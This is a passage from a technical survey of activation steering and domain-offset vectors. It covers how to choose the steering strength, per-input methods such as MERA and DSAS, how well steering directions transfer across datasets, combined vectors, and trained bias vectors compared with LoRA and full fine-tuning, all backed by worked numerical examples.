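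The prediction of an S-shaped curve was less reliable, and the appendix calls it "more often true than false". Some of the failures came from the measurement. Another language model judged whether each text showed the concept, and when the concept was evil, it initially counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as signs of it. This made the curve rise too early, and a stricter instruction removed most of that false rise. The theory also did not generally identify which words would dominate when the edit was in a middle layer, though it did at the final layer.

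The paper recommends first finding the largest strength at which the output is still varied and still depends on the prompt. Below that limit, it recommends using the strength that produces the most of the concept without lowering quality by more than a set amount.

### What carries over to classifiers

The formula for word probabilities also holds for a classifier with a linear head and softmax outputs, which turn scores into probabilities. Classes replace words, and w(c)·v, the effect of the vector on the score of class c, replaces M. Here the formula holds without any assumption about training. With many classes, some become more likely and then less likely as the strength grows. With two classes, the probability of one only rises as the other's falls, as expected when an edit moves a cut-off. A large enough edit assigns every input to the same class.

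The limit applies to edits that add the same vector to every input. The projection edit instead moves inputs on opposite sides of the class-0 mean in opposite directions, so the model generally keeps assigning both labels no matter how large λ gets.

The result on cross-entropy does not carry over to the target domain, because it assumes that the model already fits the data on which it is tested. For a two-class logistic classifier, adding αv changes the cross-entropy at a rate, starting from α = 0, of

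w·v × (average predicted probability of class 1 − true share of class 1)

Training makes the bracket zero on the source data, which agrees with the theory. In a new domain it usually isn't zero, so a small edit in the right direction lowers the loss. For example, if half the texts contain a hidden message but a detector gives them an average probability of 0.3, raising all the scores helps. But the right direction depends on the true share of class 1, which can't be read directly from unlabelled data.

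The second step of the selection rule doesn't carry over to classifiers either. It favours the edit strength that produces the most of a concept, which is the aim when steering generated text. In a classifier, it would favour the strength that flags the most texts within the quality budget, but flagging more texts doesn't necessarily make a detector more accurate.

### Setting the strength for each input

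Since an edit that helps in the target domain can still harm source inputs, a system that receives both might benefit from a strength that varies. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, introduced a method called MERA that calculates a strength for each input. They train a linear probe, a simple model that reads a hidden representation h and predicts the language model's error as w·h. The error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. MERA then looks for the smallest change that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ:

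- if w·h ≤ τ, leave h unchanged;
- if w·h > τ, add ((τ − w·h)/‖w‖²) w.

For example, let τ be 0.5 and the length of w be 0.2. A representation with a predicted error of 0.8 moves by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 units, one with a predicted error of 0.6 moves by 0.5 units, and one with 0.4 stays where it is. (The paper also writes the coefficient as a maximum of zero and this fraction. It should be a minimum, because the fraction is negative whenever an edit is needed.)

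The threshold still has to come from somewhere. Hedström and colleagues try K candidates on N labelled calibration examples and accept only those that raise accuracy by more than

√(ln(2K/δ) / (2N))

They set δ to 0.01, aiming for 99% confidence that the improvement is real. If no candidate passes, MERA leaves the model unedited.

MERA's test protects against harmful edits but needs many labels. With ten candidates and 1,000 labelled examples, the accuracy gain has to exceed 6.2 percentage points. Average gains in the hidden-message experiments were 1.1 to 5.6 points, so the test would have rejected edits with gains that small. Accepting a gain of 2 points would take about 9,500 labelled examples. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the later inputs, so under domain shift they must be labelled target data.

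Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, separate the decision when to edit from the edit itself. Their method, DSAS, trains a logistic classifier at each edited layer to recognise representations of unwanted text. Its output g(h), between 0 and 1, determines how much of the edit to apply:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

Here T is any existing edit. If T adds λv, the formula reduces to h + λg(h)v, so the strength of the edit is set separately for each token. In the main tests, the goal was to make language models write less toxic text. The classifiers were trained on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences, with the representations first reduced to five dimensions to limit overfitting. Another 32 harmless sentences helped define the edit. At inference, the method adds roughly one multiplication and one addition per dimension.

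The next table shows the percentage of output that was toxic on a set of test prompts. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report the setting with the least toxic output among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test by at most 3%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text.

| Direction | Strength | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
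|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | – | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| difference of means | same for all tokens | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| difference of means | DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| linear classifier | same for all tokens | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| linear classifier | MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| linear classifier | DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |

On all three models, varying the strength of the edit did better than keeping it fixed, for both kinds of direction. MERA improved on a fixed edit along a classifier's direction, but overall it did no better than a fixed edit along the difference of means. So the choice of direction mattered about as much as MERA's adjustment of the strength. The settings in the table were chosen using the same measurements that are reported, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic, though the same rule was used for every method.

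*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar benefit on trivia questions, where the aim was to make models admit that they did not know an answer. It compares a vector applied only when a probe detects likely ignorance with the same kind of vector applied to every question, at a strength that causes equal side effects. On questions that the models got wrong with low confidence, the selective edit raised the rate of admitting ignorance by 29 points in a Llama model, compared with 25 for the uniform edit. The selective and uniform gains were 25 and 12 points in a Qwen model, and 17 and 15 in a Gemma model.

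An edit may fail to fix a problem even when a probe can detect it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe recognised one type of failure with 71.6% balanced accuracy, but none of 29 fixed edits corrected it. The failure direction overlapped heavily with the computation the model needed for the task. The probe still helped decide which answers to withhold, although its AUROC was only 0.61.

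None of the domain offsets in the five cases used a gate like DSAS's. One could train such a gate to distinguish source from target inputs, which requires no class labels. It would help when both kinds arrive in one stream, since source inputs would keep nearly their original representations. If every input comes from the new domain, the gate should always be close to 1 and would add little.

### Choosing a strength without target labels

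Tuning the strength α on labelled target data gives up the main advantage of a domain offset, which is that it needs no such labels. For a two-class linear head, tuning also makes the vector unnecessary. Each α corresponds to one cut-off on the score, so searching over α is the same as searching for the best cut-off. Any other vector that changes the score, even a random one, would give the same decisions after tuning if the search allowed every strength and both signs.

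This is one reason to compare a tuned edit with an equally tuned random vector, as Kirtane and Huang did.

Source labels cannot replace target labels for choosing the edit strength. Training has already fitted the head to the source data, so unless the model is overfitted or incompletely trained, a strength of zero will work best on those data, however large an edit the target needs.

A third option is to tune the strength on other, labeled domains and apply it to the new one. The MathOctopus test by Kirtane and Huang came close to this and kept about half the gain. The approach assumes that the new shift resembles the earlier ones in size and direction.

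Unlabelled target data can at least rule out some strengths. If the classifier gives nearly every input the same label, the edit is probably too strong. This check is similar to the first step of the rule that Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose. Choosing the strength that makes the classifier most confident risks the same collapse as entropy minimization.

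## When a direction from one dataset fails on another

Adjusting an edit's strength cannot fix a direction that is wrong for the new data. Some directions transfer from one dataset to another almost unchanged, while others push many inputs the wrong way even within the dataset they came from.

### A direction that carried over

Python and TypeScript let programmers declare what type of value a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text, but don't require it. Language models can fill in missing types, but *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2025) shows that changes that don't affect what a program does easily mislead them. Lucchetti and Guha took real programs in which a model predicted a type correctly, then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other type declarations, one at a time, until the model gave a wrong answer.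 In one Python program, renaming the variable "config" to "\_\_tmp0" changed the answer from "dict", a standard Python type, to "Repository", which the model had made up.

The edit vector v is the average difference between the representations of each original program and its altered version (original minus altered) at the last token before the missing type.

If we treat the original programs as the source domain and the altered ones as the target, adding v subtracts the domain offset. Lucchetti and Guha computed v from hundreds of pairs, then added it at five neighbouring layers while the model worked on other altered programs.

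The table gives the percentage of types that StarCoderBase-1B, a small code model, predicted correctly after the edit. The figures come from Lucchetti and Guha (2024), an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Without an edit, every score would be zero, because the tests contain only programs the model had got wrong.

| Change to the program | Python: random vector | Python vector | TypeScript vector | TypeScript: random vector | TypeScript vector | Python vector |
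|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rename variables | 17 | 24 | 24 | 26 | 29 | 20 |
| rename types | 10 | 90 | 85 | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| remove declarations | 20 | 48 | 38 | 31 | 41 | 36 |
| rename types and variables | 13 | 56 | 38 | 9 | 49 | 55 |
| rename types, remove declarations | 11 | 60 | 60 | 11 | 63 | 64 |
| rename variables, remove declarations | 18 | 39 | 26 | 22 | 30 | 36 |
| all changes | 16 | 36 | 27 | 11 | 51 | 34 |

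(The first three columns of figures are tests on Python programs and the last three are tests on TypeScript programs.)

Because the model starts from zero, almost any disturbance corrects some errors. Random vectors corrected 9% to 31% of them, so a fair comparison uses each vector's lead over a random one. Averaged over the seven rows, the TypeScript vectors had 78% of the Python vectors' lead on Python programs, and the Python vectors had 93% of the TypeScript vectors' lead on TypeScript programs. Transfer was weaker when all the changes occurred together, with a little over half of the lead remaining for both languages. For renamed variables, even the language's own vector barely beat a random one, so there was little lead to transfer.

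The 2025 version repeats the experiment with five models and finds similar transfer. It also tests prompts that contain two worked examples, and these almost always corrected fewer errors than the vectors did. The vectors did worst where the model's wrong answer would still have passed an automatic type check (r = −0.69 across models, languages and kinds of change). Many of those answers were vague rather than false, such as a type that permits any value.

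The design favours transfer in two ways. Both members of a pair have the same content, as with the matched sentences for accents, and the same kinds of change caused the errors in both languages, so the two vectors had similar shifts to correct. These tests don't measure how many correct predictions the vectors would spoil, because the model made no correct predictions without them.

### Vectors that are unreliable at home

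Steering vectors for a model's behaviour are much less reliable. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) tested them on two chat models and found that the effect varied greatly between questions and, for many questions, was the opposite of the intended one. The same behaviours were hard to steer in both models, which suggests that the problem lies mostly in the dataset. Effects were also smaller when the prompt contained instructions that were absent from the data used to build the vector.

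In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for the reason in the geometry of the representations. A short paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the same experiments, so the two count as one piece of evidence. The experiments used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set was about one trait, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

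For each question i, Braun appended first the answer that shows the trait and then the one that doesn't, and recorded the representation at the answer in layer 13. The difference between the two is dᵢ, and the steering vector is the average over 250 questions:

dᵢ = zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻

v = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

Braun then added v at strength 1 while the model answered 500 other questions from the same set, and measured whether this raised the score of the answer that matched the trait relative to the score of the other answer. The relative score fell on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, and 50% is what a vector with no consistent effect would produce.

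Two quantities computed from the training pairs predicted which datasets would be unreliable. One is how well the individual differences agree with the vector in direction, measured by the average cosine:

agreement = (1/n) Σ (dᵢ·v) / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

The other is how well the two kinds of answer separate along v. It is the d′ of the earlier sections, applied to the positions of the representations along v:

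d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the two groups, and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher d′ were both correlated with a larger average effect and with fewer questions pushed the wrong way. All of these Spearman rank correlations were statistically significant.

In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference dᵢ was about twice as long as the average v, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. The average is shorter because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel. If all the dᵢ have about the same length, the agreement is the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 in the least steerable. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical difference would then point about 60° away from v.

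Changing the prompt format did not help. Braun computed vectors with seven formats, some of which added instructions or worked examples. Cosine similarities between the vectors for one behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly best, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with the others.

### What the two predictors can't tell apart

Low agreement alone doesn't establish Braun's conclusion that the unreliable behaviours have no good linear direction in the model. Suppose the answer that shows the trait is labelled A in half the questions and B in the other half. Each difference is then b + ℓ or b − ℓ, where b represents the trait and ℓ the difference between the letters. The letters cancel in the average, so v equals b, the right vector. But if ℓ is perpendicular to b and three times as long, the agreement is only 1/√10, about 0.32.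 ℓ doesn't affect the separation along v, because it is perpendicular to v, so a dataset with low agreement and high d′ may still have a usable vector.

In the least steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along v, but a logistic regression found a direction that separated them almost completely. This is weak evidence that the difference of means missed a good linear direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 representations used to fit the regression. Each representation has 4,096 entries, and with more dimensions than points, a flat boundary can nearly always separate the points however one labels them. A test on new questions would have shown whether the direction separates the groups there too.

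The evidence is also correlational and comes from one model and one type of question. Both measures take little compute, though, and could serve as warning signs. Someone with matched pairs, such as slides of the same tissue from two scanners, could check how closely the differences within each pair agree before using a domain offset. This check requires pairs because it compares their individual differences.

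### New questions, new datasets

Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested whether such vectors still work in a new setting. They built vectors for traits such as honesty, extraversion and political bias from multiple-choice questions, and used them in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At moderate strengths, the vectors had the intended effect on average on other questions of the same kind. Hao and colleagues then wrote 540 new questions resembling those users might ask, half with two answer options and half open-ended. The vectors made "no obvious difference" on these questions.

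The scoring changed along with the questions. On the multiple-choice questions, Hao and colleagues counted how often the model picked the answer that shows the trait. On the new questions, another language model rated each answer for the trait and for coherence, and they multiplied the two ratings. A vector that strengthened the trait but made the text slightly less coherent could therefore score no better than no vector. They also averaged over nine traits, which could hide a few successes. The result is a good reason not to assume that a direction will transfer, but the scoring and averaging may explain part of the failure.

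More recently, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) found broad transfer. The researchers gave models exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning. The steering vector is the mean representation of reasoning that mentions the hint minus the mean representation of reasoning that doesn't. Adding it should make the model acknowledge the hint more often.

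It did so reliably only in the largest of three models, Gemma-3 12B. With the professor hint, the share of answers that acknowledged the hint rose by 26 percentage points on MMLU (a knowledge test), 10 on BBH (reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (hard science questions). A vector's source mattered much less than where Nguyen and colleagues applied it. On GPQA, a vector built with one of four hints worked about as well on another hint as that hint's own vector. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from BBH and MMLU didn't help on their own datasets but did help on GPQA.

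Some of these effects are small. Each test set had 129 to 165 questions, so a gain of 6 points is eight to ten answers. The transfer tables also compare only vectors built to increase acknowledgment. If the gain depends mainly on the test set, a random vector of the same length would be a useful comparison, since random vectors also produced some gains in the experiments on other languages and on program types.

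Nguyen and colleagues expected vectors that transfer well to point in similar directions, and sometimes they did. For three of the four hints, the vectors in Gemma-3 12B had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82 with each other. However, the BBH vector worked on other datasets even though it didn't resemble their vectors. In Qwen, the vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, but most had little effect.

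The cosine between two vectors doesn't reliably show whether they affect the output in the same way, because it counts all directions equally, including those that the later layers ignore. Suppose representations have two entries and the rest of the network responds only to the first. Then (1, 3) and (1, −3) change the output by the same amount despite a cosine of −0.8, while (1, 3) and (−1, 3) have opposite effects despite a cosine of 0.8. A cosine therefore can't replace testing the vector on the new data.

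### Four reasons for failure

A direction can fail for at least four reasons, and the remedies differ.

The shift may vary between inputs, so that its average fits few of them. Take the one-dimensional classifier from earlier, with source classes centred at 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a cut-off of 1. Now let the target contain two groups, for example recordings from two microphones. The new domain raises every value in group A by 1 and lowers every value in group B by 1. With equal numbers in both groups, the average shift is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing and accuracy stays at 73.9%. With unequal numbers, the edit helps the larger group at the expense of the smaller one:

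| Groups A and B | Subtracted from every input | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 (the average shift) | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 80% and 20% | nothing | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| 80% and 20% | 0.6 (the average shift) | 82.2% | 63.5% | 78.5% |
| any mix | each group's own shift | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

In the third row, the overall figure improves by almost five points while group B loses more than ten. The average effect can be positive even when the vector pushes a sizeable minority of cases in the wrong direction, as in Braun's data.

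A class direction can also contain topic or style. Suppose class and topic each add a fixed vector to the representation, c for belonging to class 1 and t for being about sport. If a share p₁ of class 1 and a share p₀ of class 0 is about sport, the difference between the class means is

μ₁ − μ₀ = c + (p₁ − p₀)t

If 70% of class 1 and 30% of class 0 is about sport, and t is five times as long as c, the topic part of the vector is twice as long as the class part. The vector may still separate the classes in the source, where topic predicts class, but cause errors in a domain where it doesn't. Lei and colleagues suspect that something similar caused their failure on iMEC texts. Balancing the topics across the classes removes the second term. Using pairs that differ only in the property of interest, like the programs above, removes it automatically.

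A class direction estimated accurately on the source dataset may still be wrong for the target, because the classes can differ along another direction there. If the angle between the two directions is θ, moving a representation one unit along the source direction moves it cos θ units along the target direction. That is half the intended distance at 60° and zero at 90°. Beyond 90°, the edit moves the representation the opposite way along the target direction. This may explain the weak results with vectors from unrelated languages. More source data won't help, because the source direction is already correct for the source.

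Finally, the relation between the representation and the class, or between the two domains, may be nonlinear. If class 0 lies around 0 and class 1 lies in two equal clusters around −4 and 4, both classes have the same mean, so the class direction is zero even though the classes barely overlap. Domain differences can also be nonlinear. For example, a nonlinear classifier could still often identify the site of the brain scans after they were corrected.

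All four can produce the same disappointing accuracy, so telling them apart takes further measurements:

| Possible cause | What to check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| shift varies between inputs | whether vectors from different subgroups have the same effect | subgroup labels or matched pairs |
| class mixed with topic or style | whether the vector works better after balancing the topics | source labels for class and topic |
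| classes differ another way in the target | whether the target classes separate along the source vector | some labelled target data |
| relation not linear | whether a nonlinear classifier beats a linear one on new inputs | enough labelled data to train and test both |

### Combining directions for a new task

If one direction is wrong for a task, a mixture of several might be right. In *Steer2Adapt*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from a small set of ready-made vectors and search for the best weights:

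z′ = z + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₖvₖ

For reasoning tasks, the vectors represent five personality traits, including conscientiousness and openness. For safety tasks, they represent fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. Each vector comes from contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and requires no task data.

The weights do need such data. Han and colleagues take 12 labelled examples, balanced between ones that the model gets right and ones that it gets wrong, and look for weights that maximise

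J = Σ(wrong examples) rise in the correct answer's probability − Σ(right examples) penalty

The penalty is heaviest when a right answer becomes wrong and lighter when the model only becomes less confident. This discourages mixtures that fix a few errors but disrupt the model's other answers. The search uses Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the mixture weights tried so far to choose the next ones. It runs the language model on the examples for every candidate but computes no gradients. The resulting weighted sum is a single vector, so adding it takes no more compute than adding any other.

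The next table gives average scores over nine tasks, calculated from Han and colleagues' results for each task. The "best single concept" is the combination of vector and strength, out of 20, that did best on the same 12 examples.

| Method | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Mistral (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 66.9 | 72.7 | 56.2 |
| difference of means from the task's examples | 65.4 | 69.9 | 58.1 |
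| best single concept | 68.2 | 72.8 | 60.4 |
| weighted sum (*Steer2Adapt*) | 72.4 | 75.3 | 62.0 |

The weighted sum scored 4.6 points higher on average than no edit. The paper's figure of 8.2% appears to be relative to the starting score. The weighted sum beat the best single concept by 4.2 points on Llama but only 1.6 on Mistral. The difference of means did badly, but 12 examples are very few for estimating a vector with thousands of entries. Braun needed about 150 pairs before the direction stabilized.

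When Han and colleagues used the safety vectors on five reasoning tasks, performance dropped sharply on all of them, but adding a few loosely related vectors to the right set did little harm. Users of the method therefore have to know in advance which concepts a task depends on. The mixtures of vectors also lowered accuracy on tests of English grammar by 2.4 points on average.

A weighted sum can correct a direction that points the wrong way or contains an unwanted topic, if the vectors being summed include what is missing. It can't help with the two microphones, because the same vector is still added to every input. Handling them requires weights that vary between inputs.

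### A different mixture for every image

*Test-Time Spectrum-Aware Latent Steering for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Dafnis and Metaxas, 2025) introduces STS, a method that computes separate weights for each image. STS works with CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. To classify an image x, CLIP compares the image's vector with the vector z(c) of a short text for each class c, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity. STS shifts the class vectors while keeping the image's vector fixed.

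The available directions come from the class vectors themselves. A singular value decomposition finds the directions along which those vectors vary most, and STS keeps the leading ones as the columns of a matrix B. For each image it learns a short list of weights γ and moves all the class vectors by the same amount:

z′(c) = (z(c) + Bγ) / ‖z(c) + Bγ‖

The shift can change the prediction only because each shifted class vector is then divided by its length, and the shift lengthens some class vectors more than others. Without the division, the shift would add the same number, x·Bγ, to the score of every class, so the highest-scoring class would stay the same.

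To find γ without labels, STS makes 63 randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the image and keeps the 10% of all 64 versions on which CLIP is most confident. It then takes one gradient step on γ to lower the entropy of their average prediction. STS resets γ to zero for the next image, so errors can't build up as they did when entropy minimization changed a model's weights over many batches.

On four variants of ImageNet with unusual images, sketches or newly collected photographs, average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 62.6%. Dafnis and Metaxas highlight a gain of 7.8 points, but that result also uses an average of seven text templates per class, which alone accounts for 2.2 points. More than half of the gain without templates came from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, where accuracy rose from 47.9% to 61.2%. On ten other datasets, covering subjects from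 flowers to satellite images, average accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 63.9%, and accuracy on the satellite images fell from 42.0% to 38.3%.

Some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than steering. STS averages its final prediction over the versions of the image it classifies most confidently, while the unadapted CLIP uses only the original. Cropping can remove a distracting background, which could help particularly on ImageNet-A. Running the same averaging with γ fixed at zero would show how much the shift adds.

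STS needs neither labels nor source images, but it has to encode 64 versions of every image. With the seven templates, this took 0.09 seconds per image and 1.4 GB of memory, compared with 0.02 seconds and 0.83 GB for plain CLIP. Test-time prompt tuning, which learns part of the text prompt for each image by backpropagating through the text encoder, took 0.75 seconds and 17.6 GB. STS only adds vectors from a fixed set of directions, so Dafnis and Metaxas expect that complex, nonlinear shifts may need a more flexible correction.

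## What a fixed vector can do in place of fine-tuning

An edit vector is far smaller than a fine-tuned weight matrix, and a mean difference needs no training. Studies that train the vector help us estimate how much accuracy is lost by using this simpler method instead of fine-tuning, because they show what adding a fixed vector can achieve when the vector is good.

### What each method costs

The table compares changes at one layer of width 4,096. The figures for LoRA and full fine-tuning cover a single square weight matrix, although a real layer has several.

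| | Domain offset | Trained vector | Rank-8 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 4,096 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 16,777,216 |
| Size at 16 bits per number | 8 kB | 8 kB | 131 kB | 34 MB |
| Gradients | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Target data | unlabelled | usually labelled | usually labelled | usually labelled |
| How to undo it | stop adding it | stop adding it | remove the added product | reload the original weights |

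Storage matters most when there are many domains. For 100 hospitals, separate copies of a model with 8 billion parameters would take 1.6 TB, while 100 vectors at one layer would take less than 1 MB. The saving over LoRA is less important because the smallest standard LoRA for Llama 3 8B has only about 3 million parameters, or 6 MB, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

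Training fewer parameters does not reduce compute and memory use proportionally. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) trained only 100,352 parameters in a model with 7.6 billion, but still had to run the whole model and backpropagate through it. Most of the memory went to activations and to generating answers. A trained vector therefore loses much of a domain offset's advantage in compute and memory.

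### What a constant can express

A linear layer computes Wx + b. Full fine-tuning can change both W and b, LoRA changes W, and an edit vector changes only b, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out. Compare an edit vector v with a LoRA of rank 1:

edit: Wx + b + v

LoRA: Wx + b + (a·x)u

A fixed vector and a rank-1 LoRA both add a vector with a fixed direction, but LoRA scales it depending on the input x. This would help with the two microphones in the previous section, one of which raises every value by 1 while the other lowers it by 1. Suppose a second entry of the representation is 1 for the first microphone and −1 for the second. A rank-1 LoRA can correct both groups by subtracting that entry from the value, but a fixed vector can't because it shifts both groups by the same amount.

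A fixed vector can still have different effects on different inputs once it has passed through later layers. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, show how this happens in an image generator that processes text and image tokens together. Each image token divides its attention between the two kinds by comparing its own vector, the query q, with a vector called a key for every token. If m is the share of attention on text and the edit adds the same vector δ to every text key, the new share m′ satisfies

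m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × e^(q·δ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. Take two image tokens that each put half their attention on text. If q·δ/√d is 1 for one and −1 for the other, their shares become 73% and 27%. In the real model, normalization makes the shift in the keys differ somewhat between tokens, which is another way for the frozen network to turn one constant into many different changes.

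### Training vectors for mathematical reasoning

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) added one trainable vector at the end of every layer and froze everything else. They trained these vectors with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. They also trained a rank-4 LoRA and the full model in the same way. The table gives accuracy in percent for models trained and tested on the same data set, either GSM8K (school maths problems) or MATH (harder problems).

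| Model | Data set | No training | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
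| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

On average, the vectors scored 2.9 points below full fine-tuning, and LoRA scored 0.6 points below it. The gaps widen to 4.3 and 2.0 points without the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, where full fine-tuning did unusually badly, perhaps for lack of tuning.

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LoRA recovered about 80% of the accuracy that the vectors had missed, more than for any other model. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, it recovered only 43%, so the paper's statement that LoRA "always bridges the remaining gap" is too strong. For the Instruct model, the vectors did slightly better than LoRA.

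The near-zero starting scores exaggerate how much the models learned. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a particular formatting command, so a model could solve a problem and get no credit for it.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that part of the improvement can come from changing how the model begins its answer. The researchers trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six maths tests. Vectors in every layer raised accuracy from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. The best vectors at a single layer reached about 40%. A vector at the last layer alone reached 29.4%, mostly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of the prompt, with no vector, produced about three quarters of the last-layer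 vector's gain.

Vakada and colleagues trained such vectors without labels, which brings the method closer to domain adaptation. The model answered each test problem several times, and the training rewarded answers that agreed with the majority. On 500 problems from MATH, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 45.9% to 76.7%, compared with 77.0% for full fine-tuning and 69.3% for a LoRA with the same number of trained parameters. On 4,500 other problems, not used in training, the vectors raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9%, about four fifths of the gain on the original 500. Full fine-tuning had a larger lead with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reaching 83.8% compared with 79.5% for the vectors.

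### Trained vectors and mean differences

These vectors are trained rather than computed as mean differences, so their results give a rough upper limit on what averaging could achieve with vectors in the same places. Averaging may not reach that limit. Meral and colleagues measured the difference directly.

They took image and video generators that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning, and tried to reproduce each improvement by adding fixed vectors to the frozen original model. They trained the vectors to make the original model's output match the improved model's, without using the reward. For comparison, they also computed mean-difference vectors by averaging the improved model's activations minus the original's on the same inputs. The table shows the share of the improvement that each kind of vector recovered.

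| Generator | What the reward measured | Mean difference | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, trained less cautiously | human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | correct text in the image | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | correct objects and arrangement | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | human preference | 79.0% | 96.3% |
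| Wan2.1 (video) | human preference | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | visual reasoning | 60.8% | 89.8% |

("Less cautiously" means without a penalty for moving away from the original model.)

The trained vectors recovered most of each improvement from fine-tuning, and on one video model they exceeded it. For SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 288,768 parameters, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA they were trained to imitate. Random vectors of the same magnitudes made SD3.5-M's preference score much worse, so the improvement depended on the vectors' directions.

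The mean difference failed for two reasons. For human preference on SD3.5-M, it pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short, and lengthening it raised its share from 61% to 79%. For text in images, it pointed in the wrong direction. The part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the mean difference kept 96% of their gain, so changing the editing strength could not have fixed the mean difference.

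A domain offset starts with less information than either kind of vector because it uses no example of better behaviour. The mean difference here compares an improved model with the original, so it requires fine-tuning first.

Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly on the reward, starting from zero. These reached 103.6% of the original improvement in human preference and 104.6% of the improvement in text. Training took 123 and 183 GPU hours.

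### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Vectors did less well when the fine-tuning had taught a generator something new. Meral and colleagues invented six people, made ten images of each with other generators, and used supervised training to teach FLUX.1-dev to draw them. They then fitted fixed vectors and a LoRA of the same size to each fine-tuned model. The LoRA did better for all six people, recovering 81% to 91% of the gain in facial similarity, while the vectors recovered 68% to 83%. But after reinforcement learning, a LoRA of the same size had no detectable advantage over the vectors on any model, and it did much worse on Wan2.1.

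These results suggest that a fixed vector can bring out an ability the model already has but does not easily add one it lacks. Sinii and colleagues interpret their reasoning results the same way, but they start from the working assumption that a vector can only amplify existing features. Under that assumption, any success implies that the ability was already there, so the vectors' success cannot test the assumption.

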